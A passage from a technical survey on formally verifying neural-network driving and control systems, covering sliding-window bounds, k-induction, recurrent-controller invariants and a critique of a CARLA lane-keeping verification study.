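The verifier therefore has to run only once, however long the drive, because the controller has no memory beyond its last k frames and the same window always produces the same command. For the first k − 1 steps of a drive, there are too few frames to fill the window. The software might repeat the first frame or insert black images, and W must include those windows as well.

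Condition 2 is the hard part. A verifier can check condition 1 from the network's weights, but condition 2 depends on the camera, the road, the weather and the car's motion. If W contains only windows within ε of one recorded clip, condition 2 fails as soon as the car leaves the stretch of road in the clip. A larger W makes condition 2 easier to satisfy but usually widens the output bound. In closed loop, condition 2 also depends on the controller's commands, because the steering affects what the camera records next.

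### A controller with one-number frames

Let each frame be a single number x(t) in [−1, 1], such as the sideways position of a lane marking in the image, and let the controller be

f(t) = 1.5 x(t) − 0.5 x(t−1).

If the two frames can take any values independently, f(t) lies in [−2, 2]. It reaches 2 when x(t) = 1 and x(t−1) = −1, so the marking would have to jump from one edge of the image to the other between frames.

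Now suppose that consecutive frames differ by at most 0.2. The bound is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

f(t) = x(t) + 0.5 (x(t) − x(t−1)).

The first term is at most 1 in absolute value and the second at most 0.1, so f(t) lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. This bound is exact, since x(t) = 1 and x(t−1) = 0.8 give 1.1. The window argument extends it to every step of any drive whose frames stay within the limit of 0.2.

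An engineer has to justify that limit. At five frames per second, it means the marking never moves faster than half the image width per second, which might follow from the car's top speed and sharpest turn. A similar limit on raw pixels is harder to justify, because some brightness values can change by 0.6 when a lane marking moves sideways by one pixel, as in the earlier example. A limit of 0.2 on each pixel's change would exclude ordinary driving and make condition 2 false. Limits on how far objects move suit real scenes better, but the proof then needs a camera model to translate positions into pixels.

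### Limits on how fast the command changes

A steering command can stay within its bounds and still swing from one extreme to the other in a single step. A requirement that rules this out involves two consecutive outputs and therefore two windows. In the example, the windows are (x(t−1), x(t)) and (x(t), x(t+1)).

If the verifier bounds each window separately, both outputs lie in [−1.1, 1.1] and could differ by as much as 2.2. But the windows share the frame x(t), and a verifier that treats all three frames together can use this:

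f(t+1) − f(t) = 1.5 (x(t+1) − x(t)) − 0.5 (x(t) − x(t−1)).

Each bracket is at most 0.2 in size, so the output changes by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 per step. The frames 0.2, 0, 0.2 reach this limit, with outputs of −0.1 and 0.3. The separate calculation gives a much larger number because it allows x(t) to be near 1 in one window and near −1 in the other.

Sharing the frame helps here only when motion is also limited. If all three frames are independent, the joint calculation gives a largest change of 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4, the same as the separate calculation.

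### Unrolling several steps

The same method works for requirements that involve H consecutive outputs. The H windows overlap, so together they contain k + H − 1 different frames. The verifier makes H copies of the controller, connects each copy to the k frames in its window, and treats the result as one larger network. For a controller that reads five colour frames of 84 by 28 pixels and a requirement over five outputs, the larger network reads nine frames, or 63,504 numbers, compared with 176,400 for five separate windows.

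The window argument then applies to sequences of k + H − 1 frames, here nine. If the requirement holds for every nine-frame sequence in a set, and every nine-frame stretch of the drive lies in that set, the requirement holds at every time step. One finite calculation can therefore prove a formula with no time limit, such as "always, if an obstacle is ahead in every frame, the controller brakes within one second". However, the verifier has to analyze five copies of the network at once, with about five times as many undecided neurons.

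### Turning a formula into a network

The verifier also needs a single number to bound. This can be the formula's robustness value, which STL2NN, the ReLU construction by Hashemi and colleagues, computes. The network's first layer evaluates every basic condition at every time step. The later layers take the minimum or maximum of each pair of values, then repeat this on the results until one value remains, so an "always" over 100 steps needs seven rounds. The depth grows logarithmically with the number of steps and linearly with the length of the formula.

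The two-frame controller shows what this can prove. Take the requirement that the output is at most 1.04 at one or both of any two consecutive steps. Its robustness is

max(1.04 − f(t), 1.04 − f(t+1)).

Separate bounds cannot prove it, because each output can reach 1.1. With the three frames together, a weighted average of the outputs is enough:

⅓ f(t) + ⅔ f(t+1) = x(t+1) + ⅙ (x(t) − x(t−1)) ≤ 1 + 0.2/6 ≈ 1.033.

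The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their weighted average, so at least one of the outputs is at most 1.034. Therefore the robustness is positive and the requirement holds. A verifier that uses linear envelopes can find this proof by choosing a suitable slope for the lower line of the ReLU inside the maximum.

Hashemi and colleagues attached STL2NN to an unrolled closed loop of a controller and a vehicle model, both small ReLU networks that work with state vectors. The input was a small box of starting states, and the output was the formula's robustness, whose range they computed with both exact and approximate star sets.

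| Requirement | Exact range and time | Approximate range and time |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one region and avoid two others, 100 steps | 0.0150 to 0.0161, 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256, 35 s |
| The same kind of task in three dimensions, 50 steps | 0.0058 to 0.0058, 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136, 43 s |
| Recover a safe following distance within 3 steps, 53 steps | 15.9 to 38.5, 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7, 24 s |

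The approximate method was enough to prove the following-distance requirement, where the margin was large. In the other two tasks, the margin was smaller than the approximation error, so only the exact method gave a proof. More complicated formulas also took longer to verify. For another small system, proving that it visited two regions in order took 78 seconds. Three regions took 1,955 seconds and four took 2,369, although the horizon grew only from 32 steps to 35. When the last visit had to happen one step later, the formula became false, and the verifier rejected it in 1,023 seconds.

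For controllers with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues compute the robustness at the corners of a box of starting states. Suppose the robustness changes by at most L per unit of distance. If its lowest value at the corners exceeds L times the box's diagonal, every starting state in the box satisfies the formula. If not, they split the box and try again. This works for a few state variables but not for images, since the number of corners doubles with each added dimension.

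### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Some requirements, such as "the controller eventually brakes", have no fixed time horizon. Others concern a system whose state carries over from step to step, so a bad state might first appear after any number of steps. Bounded model checking starts from the permitted starting states, unrolls the system for n steps and searches for a violation. Finding one shows that the requirement fails, but if the search finds none, a violation could still occur at step n + 1.

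k-induction can turn a finite search into a proof for unlimited time. The k in its name is a number of steps, written n here because k is already the window length. A proof of safety has two parts:

- **Base case:** no run from a permitted start contains a bad state among its first n states.
- **Inductive step:** no sequence of n safe states, starting anywhere, leads directly to a bad state.

If a run reached a bad state, then by the base case at least n safe states would come before the first bad one. The inductive step rules this out.

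A system with five states shows why a larger n can help. States A and B lead to each other, C leads to D, D leads to E, and nothing leads to C. Runs start in A, and E is bad. With n = 1, the inductive step fails because the safe state D leads to E. With n = 2, it fails because of the sequence C, D, E. With n = 3, it succeeds because nothing leads to C, so three safe states in a row can't be followed by E. The base case also holds, since a run from A visits only A and B. If runs could start in C, the inductive step would still succeed, but a run could reach E in two steps, which only the base case would detect.

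For liveness, the verifier searches for n consecutive states that all lack the desired behaviour, again starting anywhere. If no such sequence exists, the behaviour occurs at least once in every n steps. The proof therefore gives a deadline even though the requirement did not specify one.

### whiRL 2.0 and the Aurora controller

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied these methods to a controller with a sliding window. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing n until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time. An earlier version could find violations but prove very little about long runs.

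One of their test cases was Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input consists of three measurements from each of the last ten decisions: how quickly delays are changing, how the average delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate of arrival. The network has 30 inputs, 48 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

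At each step the window drops its oldest measurements and adds new ones. When whiRL 2.0 unrolls several steps, it requires consecutive windows to agree on the nine sets of measurements they share. The same constraint reduced the bound from 2.2 to 0.4 in the two-frame example. Amir and colleagues also let Aurora start from any window, because the controller should recover from any situation.

They proved two liveness properties:

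- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof needed n = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If network conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof needed n = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

Aurora violates a related safety property, that it never lowers its rate when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues therefore searched for a bound on the decrease. They defined excellent conditions as a range for each input, then ran a binary search over the output, using the verifier to check whether a decrease of each size was possible. The search took a few seconds. The bound applies to a single window, so by the window argument it holds at every time step with excellent conditions.

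They also trained several copies of Aurora until each scored about as well as the original. Despite their similar training scores, the copies failed to slow down in different kinds of poor conditions. Some failed only when the highest past ratio of sending to arrival was at least twice the lowest, while for others the size of the ratios mattered.

Both k-induction and the overlap constraint carry over directly to windows of camera frames, but the description of the inputs does not. "Excellent conditions" is a range for each of Aurora's 30 input numbers, whereas no set of pixel ranges describes all images with a pedestrian ahead. Amir and colleagues chose network controllers partly because their inputs have clear meanings, unlike raw pixels. Size is also an obstacle, since five copies of Aurora have 240 hidden neurons, while five copies of the smallest lane-keeping network in CARLA would have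 25,760 neurons. Aurora took four and a half hours, so if the time to a proof grows anywhere near exponentially with size, a proof for the lane-keeping network could take too long to be practical.

whiRL 2.0 can also ignore selected inputs by letting them take any value. If a proof succeeds with the five oldest sets of measurements free, the property does not depend on them. An engineer could use the same test to find out how many past frames a camera controller needs for a given requirement.

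### Unrolling a recurrent controller

The window argument does not apply to a recurrent controller, because it has no fixed window, but unrolling still works for a fixed number of steps. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) proved in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* that a recurrent ReLU network and its unrolled version give the same output for every input sequence of the chosen length.

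There are two ways to build the unrolled network. "Input on start" multiplies all the inputs by their weights in the first layer and carries the results forward until they are needed. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward instead. In a test with a simulated pendulum and 16 hidden neurons, queries over eight steps took 240 to 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. Input on demand gave a much smaller problem because each raw input had two numbers, an angle and a speed, while each multiplied input had 16. For camera frames, input on start would probably have the advantage, since a raw frame has thousands of numbers and a hidden state may have a few dozen.

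The verifier also found a concrete failure. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the controller pushed in the same direction for three steps, tipping the pendulum past the limit.

In closed loop, this method repeats a lot of work because at step n it adds a new unrolled network of length n. Ten steps therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layer. A later method by Hosseini and Lomuscio carries the hidden state over from the previous step and needs only ten. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) adds a quick round of bound propagation, which determines whether many ReLUs are active or inactive before the exact calculation begins. The paper compares all three methods on a simulated moon lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons and takes five numbers as input. The table gives the time in seconds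 to check whether the lander's tilt stays below π/30 after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Repeated unrolling | Hidden state carried over | Carried over, with bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Even the fastest method needed more than six minutes for ten steps, which would be two seconds of driving at five frames per second.

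Zhang and Xu also avoid unrolling. They use hybrid zonotopes, which resemble star sets but restrict some coefficients to −1 or 1, so one object can represent many separate pieces. Each undecided ReLU adds one such coefficient. The user can cap the number of these coefficients, and the method then approximates some ReLUs, ranking them by the area of the triangle between the ReLU curve and its upper line. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Ryou, Chen and colleagues used sampling and optimization to find planes that bound the gates of LSTMs, and verified classifiers for images, speech and motion-sensor data.

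### A set of hidden states that no step leaves

To prove that a property of a recurrent controller holds for unlimited time, the verifier needs an inductive invariant for the hidden state. This is a set M that contains the initial hidden state and also contains g(h, o) for every h in M and every permitted frame o. The hidden state then stays in M forever, so a bound on the command that holds for every hidden state in M holds at every time step. The verifier has to analyze only one step of the network. In closed loop, the invariant must also cover the vehicle's state.

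A simple example is a controller with a single hidden number, h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + x(t), where h(0) = 0, x(t) lies in [−1, 1] and the command equals h(t). The set [−2, 2] is an invariant, because if |h(t−1)| ≤ 2, then |h(t)| ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Since h starts in this set, the command never exceeds 2 in magnitude. The set [−1.5, 1.5] is not an invariant, because an input of 1 moves h from 1.5 to 1.75.

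If the memory weight is 1 instead of 0.5, h can grow by 1 at every step, so no bounded set contains it at every step. Jacoby and colleagues handle such cases with bounds that grow over time. In their example, h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)), with x(t) in [−3, 3] and h starting at 0. They propose that the stored value is at most 3(t − 1) when step t begins. A step adds at most 3, so the value is at most 3t when step t + 1 begins, which matches the proposed bound. After five steps the output is at most 15. Their tool adds time as an extra input to an ordinary feedforward network, so the network hardly grows with the number of steps.

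On a small speaker-recognition network, the tool proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks, it proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries (67%) and left the rest unresolved. It proved fewer queries over longer horizons because the bounds kept growing while the real hidden values mostly did not. A bound that grows without limit also cannot be used to prove that a command stays within a fixed range forever.

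The shape of M matters when the hidden state has several numbers. In the earlier example, where the hidden state rotates by 45 degrees at each step, a regular octagon works because the rotation maps it onto itself, but no upright box works because its corners turn outside it. The verifier therefore needs sets that can represent how the hidden numbers depend on one another, and finding a good one is difficult when there are dozens of numbers.

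Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that boxes include hidden states that no real history could produce, which causes false alarms. They train a classifier to recognize hidden states the controller can reach, then sample from those states to estimate how many lead to an undesired action for a given observation, with a chosen error and confidence. The estimate can show that one controller takes undesired actions far more often than another, where a proof might leave both unresolved. But it depends on histories like those in the controller's training, and it does not rule out a rare failure.

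### What no algorithm can decide

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying controllers with memory in closed loop is undecidable in general when the formula has no fixed horizon, and decidable when it has one. The undecidability proof, in the full version of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), uses the fact that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether a network's output ever exceeds a given number could also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

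Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, argue that the problem is undecidable even for controllers without memory, because two real numbers in the environment's state can store the contents of a computer's tape. In the full version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues reject the proof given in a later journal version of that work, because the proof builds a function with a jump out of continuous functions. Their objection does not affect the result for controllers with memory.

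Although the general problem is undecidable, proofs are still possible for particular controllers. Hosseini and colleagues give three procedures, each of which can settle some cases and may return "unknown" for others.

| Procedure | "Always φ" | "Eventually φ" |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed number of steps | Can disprove | Can prove |
| Search for a loop | Cannot settle | Can disprove |
| Find an inductive invariant | Can prove | Can disprove |

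The loop search looks for a run that returns exactly to an earlier combination of vehicle state and hidden state. If φ has not held by then, the run can repeat forever without φ ever holding. But the algorithm as published reports a loop whenever the sets of possible states at two different steps overlap, which can happen even when no run repeats. Suppose a position starts anywhere in [0, 5] and grows by 1 at each step. The sets at steps 0 and 1 are [0, 5] and [1, 6], which overlap, but no run returns to an earlier position and every run eventually passes 100. A correct search has to require that a single run visits the same combination of states twice.

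Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts from all possible states and computes where the system can be after n steps. If all of those states are safe, and the system also stays safe for the first n steps from the initial states, then it is safe forever.

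The controller h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + x(t) shows how different these searches can be. Starting from h = 0, the reachable range grows from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 on either side of zero, and it never stops growing. Starting from all possible states, [−10, 10], the range shrinks to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5, which proves in four steps that the command never exceeds 2.5. Neither search can prove the exact limit of 2, because both ranges approach it without reaching it, but one line of arithmetic confirms that [−2, 2] is an invariant.

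Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on CartPole. Their recurrent controllers read only the cart's position and the pole's angle, and must infer the speeds from memory. The requirement was to keep the angle below a limit and the cart near the centre forever. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, they proved this for all four angle limits tested, in 5 to 12 seconds each. The tool found in under three seconds that a controller with a single layer of 16 neurons violated the requirement at every angle limit. For a controller with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four queries timed out after 10,000 seconds.

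The proofs assume that the cart starts centred with the pole upright, and they use a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. A camera version would replace the two readings with thousands of pixel values at every step and also need a camera model.

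## What a bound on steering says about where the car goes

A bound on every command does not limit how far a vehicle can travel. Let p be a car's sideways position in metres, and suppose that each command u moves the car directly:

p(t+1) = p(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 0.1.

A controller that outputs 0.1 at every step stays within the bound and moves the car 10 metres in 100 steps. Another controller, which outputs −0.1p capped at 0.1 in either direction, stays within the same bound but brings the car back to the centre.

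A bound that depends on the position is more useful. Suppose a verifier also proves that u ≤ 0 whenever p ≥ 1, and u ≥ 0 whenever p ≤ −1. Then a car that starts within 1.1 metres of the centre always stays within 1.1 metres, because a single step moves it by at most 0.1 when it is between −1 and 1, and the command never pushes it further out when it is outside that range. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives requirements of this kind from control strategies that are already proved safe. In its example of one car following another, the network reads a distance and a relative speed. For a camera controller, the requirement would have to cover every image that a car could record from a metre or more off centre, and describing that set of images takes a camera model.

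Open-loop properties, such as requiring the network to order a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, have also proved insufficient for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the closed loop. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and searched backwards from collisions, assuming perfect sensors, instant response to every command and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. The original networks failed in the same way without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

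Ghalan and colleagues tried to connect an open-loop bound on steering to the position of their lane-keeping car in CARLA. Their work is a good test of how much one can infer about position from such a bound without a camera model.

### Blending clear and disturbed images

They used two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road they trained one network on clear weather alone and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They verified a network only after it had held its lane in every condition it was trained on.

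Every eighth control step along the route, they captured the same view in clear weather and in each of the other conditions. They then joined each pair of images by a straight line:

x(s) = clear + s (condition − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

At s = 0 this is the clear image, and at s = 1 it is the image with the full fog, darkness or low sun. The verifier therefore has one free number per view instead of 7,056. It cuts the range of s into 16 pieces and runs CROWN, the linear-envelope method, on each piece. With only four pieces, the bound in one case came out 7% over the limit. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer and improved the bounds very little.

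Halfway along the line is not the same as fog of half the thickness. The standard optical model of fog, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses to add fog to clear photographs, gives each pixel the brightness

I = R·t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

R is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, and 14% from an object 100 metres away. Halving β raises these figures to 90% and 37%. The halfway blend gives 91% and 57%, so it shows the distant road much more clearly than fog half as thick would, and no value of β matches it at both distances. Blending causes a similar problem with low sun, because a blend can contain two sets of faint shadows. The blends include both captured images,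 but they are only a rough model of the weather in between.

### How much steering error the lane can absorb

To turn a steering error into a distance, Ghalan and colleagues use a simple model of a car with speed v and wheelbase L, the distance between its axles. A small steering error Δδ, in radians, turns the car at a rate of vΔδ/L. After a time T, the heading is wrong by vTΔδ/L. The car's sideways speed is v times the heading error, and adding it up over time gives the offset:

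y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

The car can drift 0.668 metres before it leaves the lane. Solving for the steering error, and dividing by the steering limit of 70 degrees (1.222 radians) because the network outputs a fraction of that limit, gives

tolerance = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.9408² × 1.85² × 1.222) ≈ 0.0120.

This is about 0.84 degrees. An error of that size turns the car at 2.5 degrees per second, so after 1.85 seconds it points 4.6 degrees off course and has moved 0.668 metres sideways.

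The speed, wheelbase and lane width are known, but T is an estimate of how long a steady steering error lasts before the network's own corrections take over. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane on highway laps, and kept the same value for the arterial road. Because everything else in the formula is fixed, choosing T this way also sets the tolerance, so the figure of 0.0120 is closer to a measurement from one road than to a prediction from physics. The formula would be more useful for predicting the tolerance at another speed, since doubling v cuts it to a quarter if T stays the same.

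They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a 1.7-fold range of T. The tolerance depends on T², so the highway verdicts hold over a 2.9-fold range of tolerance.

### From separate views to one verdict

For each view, the verifier bounds how far the steering can deviate from the same network's command for the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues average these deviations over the whole lap and certify the network for that condition if the average always stays within ±0.0120. The strength s may differ from view to view.

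The arterial route has 133 views, so ten strengths at each view give 10^133 combinations. Nobody could drive them all, but running the network 1,330 times, once for each strength at each view, would find the worst one. This works because the images are fixed and the average is a sum, so the worst combination is just the worst strength at each view. Ghalan and colleagues describe the combinations as impossible to sample as well as to drive, but finding the worst one doesn't require sampling them all. Bound propagation adds a guarantee for strengths between the ten tested.

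The table shows the car's largest offset from its intended path in closed-loop simulation, followed by the verifier's verdict. "Refused" means the bound exceeded the tolerance.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
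| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

Ghalan and colleagues point out that the four certificates for clear weather are trivial. The deviation is measured from the clear image, so in clear weather it is zero for any network. A network that ignored its camera and always steered straight ahead would be certified in every condition, even though it would leave the road at the first bend. The certificates are therefore useful only together with the requirement that the network first drives well in clear weather.

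That leaves twelve informative cases. The verdict matched the outcome of the drive in all six highway cases. The clear-trained network held its lane in fog, which it had never seen in training, and the verifier certified it there. The verdict also matched in four of the six cases on the arterial road, which is the stronger test because T was fitted on the highway.

### The two refusals on the arterial road

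The mixed-trained network drove the arterial road cleanly in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify either case. Ghalan and colleagues found specific strengths for each view that push the average to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. Loose bounds therefore did not cause the failures, and no sound method could certify either case over this input set.

Those strengths can change freely between neighbouring views, which are about 14 metres apart. A simulated lap has the same fog everywhere, and the search found no single strength that took the average outside the tolerance. An engineer who only needs to cover uniform conditions could use a smaller set, much like the shared disturbances for video. The verifier already computes a bound for each of the 16 pieces at every view. Averaging each piece's bounds over the views, then taking the worst of the 16 averages,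 gives a sound bound for uniform conditions with almost no extra computation. This bound might well certify both cases.

The refusals also depend on T. If T were below about 1.68 seconds instead of 1.85, both strength profiles would fall within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues mention 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time, as a plausible value within their range for the highway.

A certificate is also weak evidence of how well the car drives. The mixed-trained network was certified in low sun, where its offset reached the full 0.67 metre allowance, but not at night, where its offset was less than half of that. This is partly because the offset includes errors the network makes in clear weather, which the deviation leaves out.

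Fog was generally difficult on this road. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-condition networks and tested them for 83 laps against a stricter standard. None passed, and every network that got as far as the fog test failed it. They attribute the difference in results between the two roads to the roads' shapes. The arterial road has more straight stretches but tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 on the highway. The study had only one road of each kind, so the effect of shape is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the roads.

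### Errors that cancel on paper

The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers a whole lap. The views are 1.6 seconds apart, so 133 of them span about three and a half minutes of driving. Steering errors on different stretches of road can cancel in the average even when their effects on the car's position do not.

If the steering deviates to the left by five times the tolerance for the first half of the lap and to the right by the same amount for the second half, the average is almost zero and the network passes. The network can also pass when all the errors are in the same direction. If six consecutive views have deviations of ten times the tolerance and the rest have none, the average is 60/133, or 0.45 times the tolerance. By the formula for y, an uncorrected deviation of ten times the tolerance would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

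Ghalan and colleagues used an average because their first choice, the single worst view, rejected networks that drove cleanly. This can happen because errors that fluctuate may only make the car weave slightly, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash, as Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) explain in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. But they also found that a short error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Two of their networks had similar average steering errors on recorded images, but one completed most of its simulated trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

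A better criterion would add up the deviations over each 1.85-second stretch, weighted as the formula for y implies, and check the worst stretch. This would need a view at every control step, or 1,064 views on the arterial road instead of 133. Each view would still be a separate problem, so the calculation should take about eight times as long as the present one, which takes a few minutes. The new criterion would probably certify fewer networks, and it would need testing against real drives, because Codevilla and colleagues found that accumulating errors over several steps predicted successful driving no better than the average absolute error did.

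### Failures that the calculation does not explain

Ghalan and colleagues' most striking claim is that verification found failures between the test cases. The evidence comes from the network trained in clear conditions, which left its lane on every lap of the arterial road in fog and in low sun. The table gives the average steering deviation as a multiple of the tolerance, both with the fog or low sun at full strength and at the single strength that produced the largest deviation.

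| Condition | At full strength | At the worst strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 |

At full strength, both deviations are within the tolerance, so checking that image alone would have certified the network in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues say the car left its lane because of the intermediate strengths.

But the car never drove at the intermediate strengths, so the laps provide no evidence about them. Every failed lap took place at full strength, where the calculation gives deviations of 0.69 and 0.37, so a large deviation at s = 0.41 cannot have caused the failures. The failures are evidence that the criterion missed something at full strength. The clear-trained network's failure in low sun on the highway appears to be similar, since its deviation at full strength was also within the tolerance and no intermediate strength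 gave a larger one.

The verifier refused all three of these cases, which was the right verdict, but it did so because of blends that the car did not encounter. For fog, the evidence is also very weak, because a deviation of 1.01 would fall within the tolerance if T were about a hundredth of a second shorter.

One possible explanation is that errors on different bends cancelled in the average. Another is that the tolerance gives the whole lane allowance to the disturbance, although the network already used up to 0.42 of its 0.668 metres in clear weather, leaving as little as 0.25 metres, or 37%. If the tolerance were reduced in proportion, the deviation in fog would be well outside it and the deviation in low sun would be right at the limit. The calculation is rough because the worst clear-weather error and the worst effect of fog may occur in different places, and the fitted value of T already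 allows for some ordinary error on the highway.

Ghalan and colleagues call their results on intermediate strengths preliminary and plan to test them in closed loop. A direct test would render the clear and foggy images from the car's current position at every step, blend them at s = 0.41 and give the result to the network. Changing the fog setting in CARLA would not be enough, because thinner fog differs from a blend. If the car left its lane at s = 0.41 but stayed in it at strengths with smaller deviations, the calculation would have predicted a failure that ordinary testing missed.

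### Images from off the lane centre

A third explanation is that the verifier only used images from fixed positions along the original route. When a real car drifts to the right, its next image shows the lane from further right, and the network's response to that image determines whether the car recovers.

In the drift example, let the command be u(t) = b − k·p(t), where b = 0.05 is a constant error caused by fog and k measures how strongly the controller steers back towards the centre. The car starts at p = 0.

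| Response to drift | Position after 20 steps | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Steers back, k = 0.1 | 0.44 | Settles at 0.5 |
| No response, k = 0 | 1.00 | Drifts at a constant rate |
| Steers away, k = −0.1 | 2.86 | Drifts faster and faster |

At p = 0, all three controllers output 0.05, so a verifier that used only images from the centre would give them the same bound. Fog could also leave the command at the centre unchanged while making the lane markings too faint for the network to correct a drift. The calculated deviation would then be zero, but the car could still leave its lane after a small disturbance. The fitted value of T reflects how well the network corrected its steering on the highway, and it does not change when fog weakens those corrections.

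Testing has the same problem. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, an open-loop test scores a driving system in situations an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations it brings about itself. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving systems. The distance between each system's planned path and the recorded one had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with its closed-loop driving score, which could easily be due to chance. An open-loop score that checks for collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Open-loop tests can therefore be informative if they measure the right things, although eight systems is a small sample.

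Steering error also predicts driving success better when the test images include other viewpoints. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks and compared their steering errors on recorded images with how often they completed a trip. Among the better half of the networks, the strength of the correlation was 0.39 with images from a forward-facing camera alone, and 0.77 with added images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right.

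Ghalan and colleagues' method could also use extra viewpoints. At each point on the route, an engineer could capture images from a range of offsets and headings, and require the network to steer back towards the centre whenever the car is near the edge of its lane. With 11 offsets and 11 headings at each of the 133 points, this would take 16,093 views per condition. A proof about the car's path would still need to cover the positions between those views, which requires a model of how the image changes as the car moves.

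## Replacing the camera with a model that can be analysed

Suppose a verifier has determined that a car is between 0.2 and 0.3 metres to the right of the lane centre. To find where the car can go next, it needs every command the controller could give from there, and therefore every image the camera could record from there. A set of recorded images won't include all of these, so a camera model generates images using a function g(s, z) of the state s and a few latent inputs z. The latent inputs account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as lighting.

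If g is also a neural network, an engineer can connect its output to the controller's input:

u = C(g(s, z)).

The joined network maps a few numbers directly to a command. For the taxiing aircraft, its inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading and two latent inputs, instead of the controller's 128 pixel values. A verifier can bound this network with the methods for ordinary networks, and it has only a few input ranges to split. The joined network also excludes most of the impossible images that pixel intervals would include, because all the pixels depend on the same few numbers. However, the verifier has to analyse the camera model's neurons as well as the controller's, and the proof applies only to the modelled camera.

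### Cameras built from geometry

In a simple enough scene, an engineer can derive the function from geometry. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, did this for a robot with a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser beams. The robot moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight sides, and the scanner always faces the same way. Suppose one beam points in direction e and hits a wall whose points w satisfy a·w = b. From position p, the measured distance is

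r = (b − a·p) / (a·e).

The denominator is constant because the beam never turns, so the distance changes linearly with the robot's position until the beam passes the end of the wall and hits something else. In any region of the floor where each beam keeps hitting the same wall, the whole LiDAR image is a linear function of position plus a constant.

To find these pieces, the algorithm draws a line from every obstacle corner backwards along each beam direction until it meets a wall. These lines mark the positions where a beam moves from one wall to another. Sun and colleagues write that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of beams and corners, but the growth is only quadratic. With 8 beams, 12 corners and 12 walls, there are at most 108 straight segments, which can enclose fewer than 6,000 pieces.

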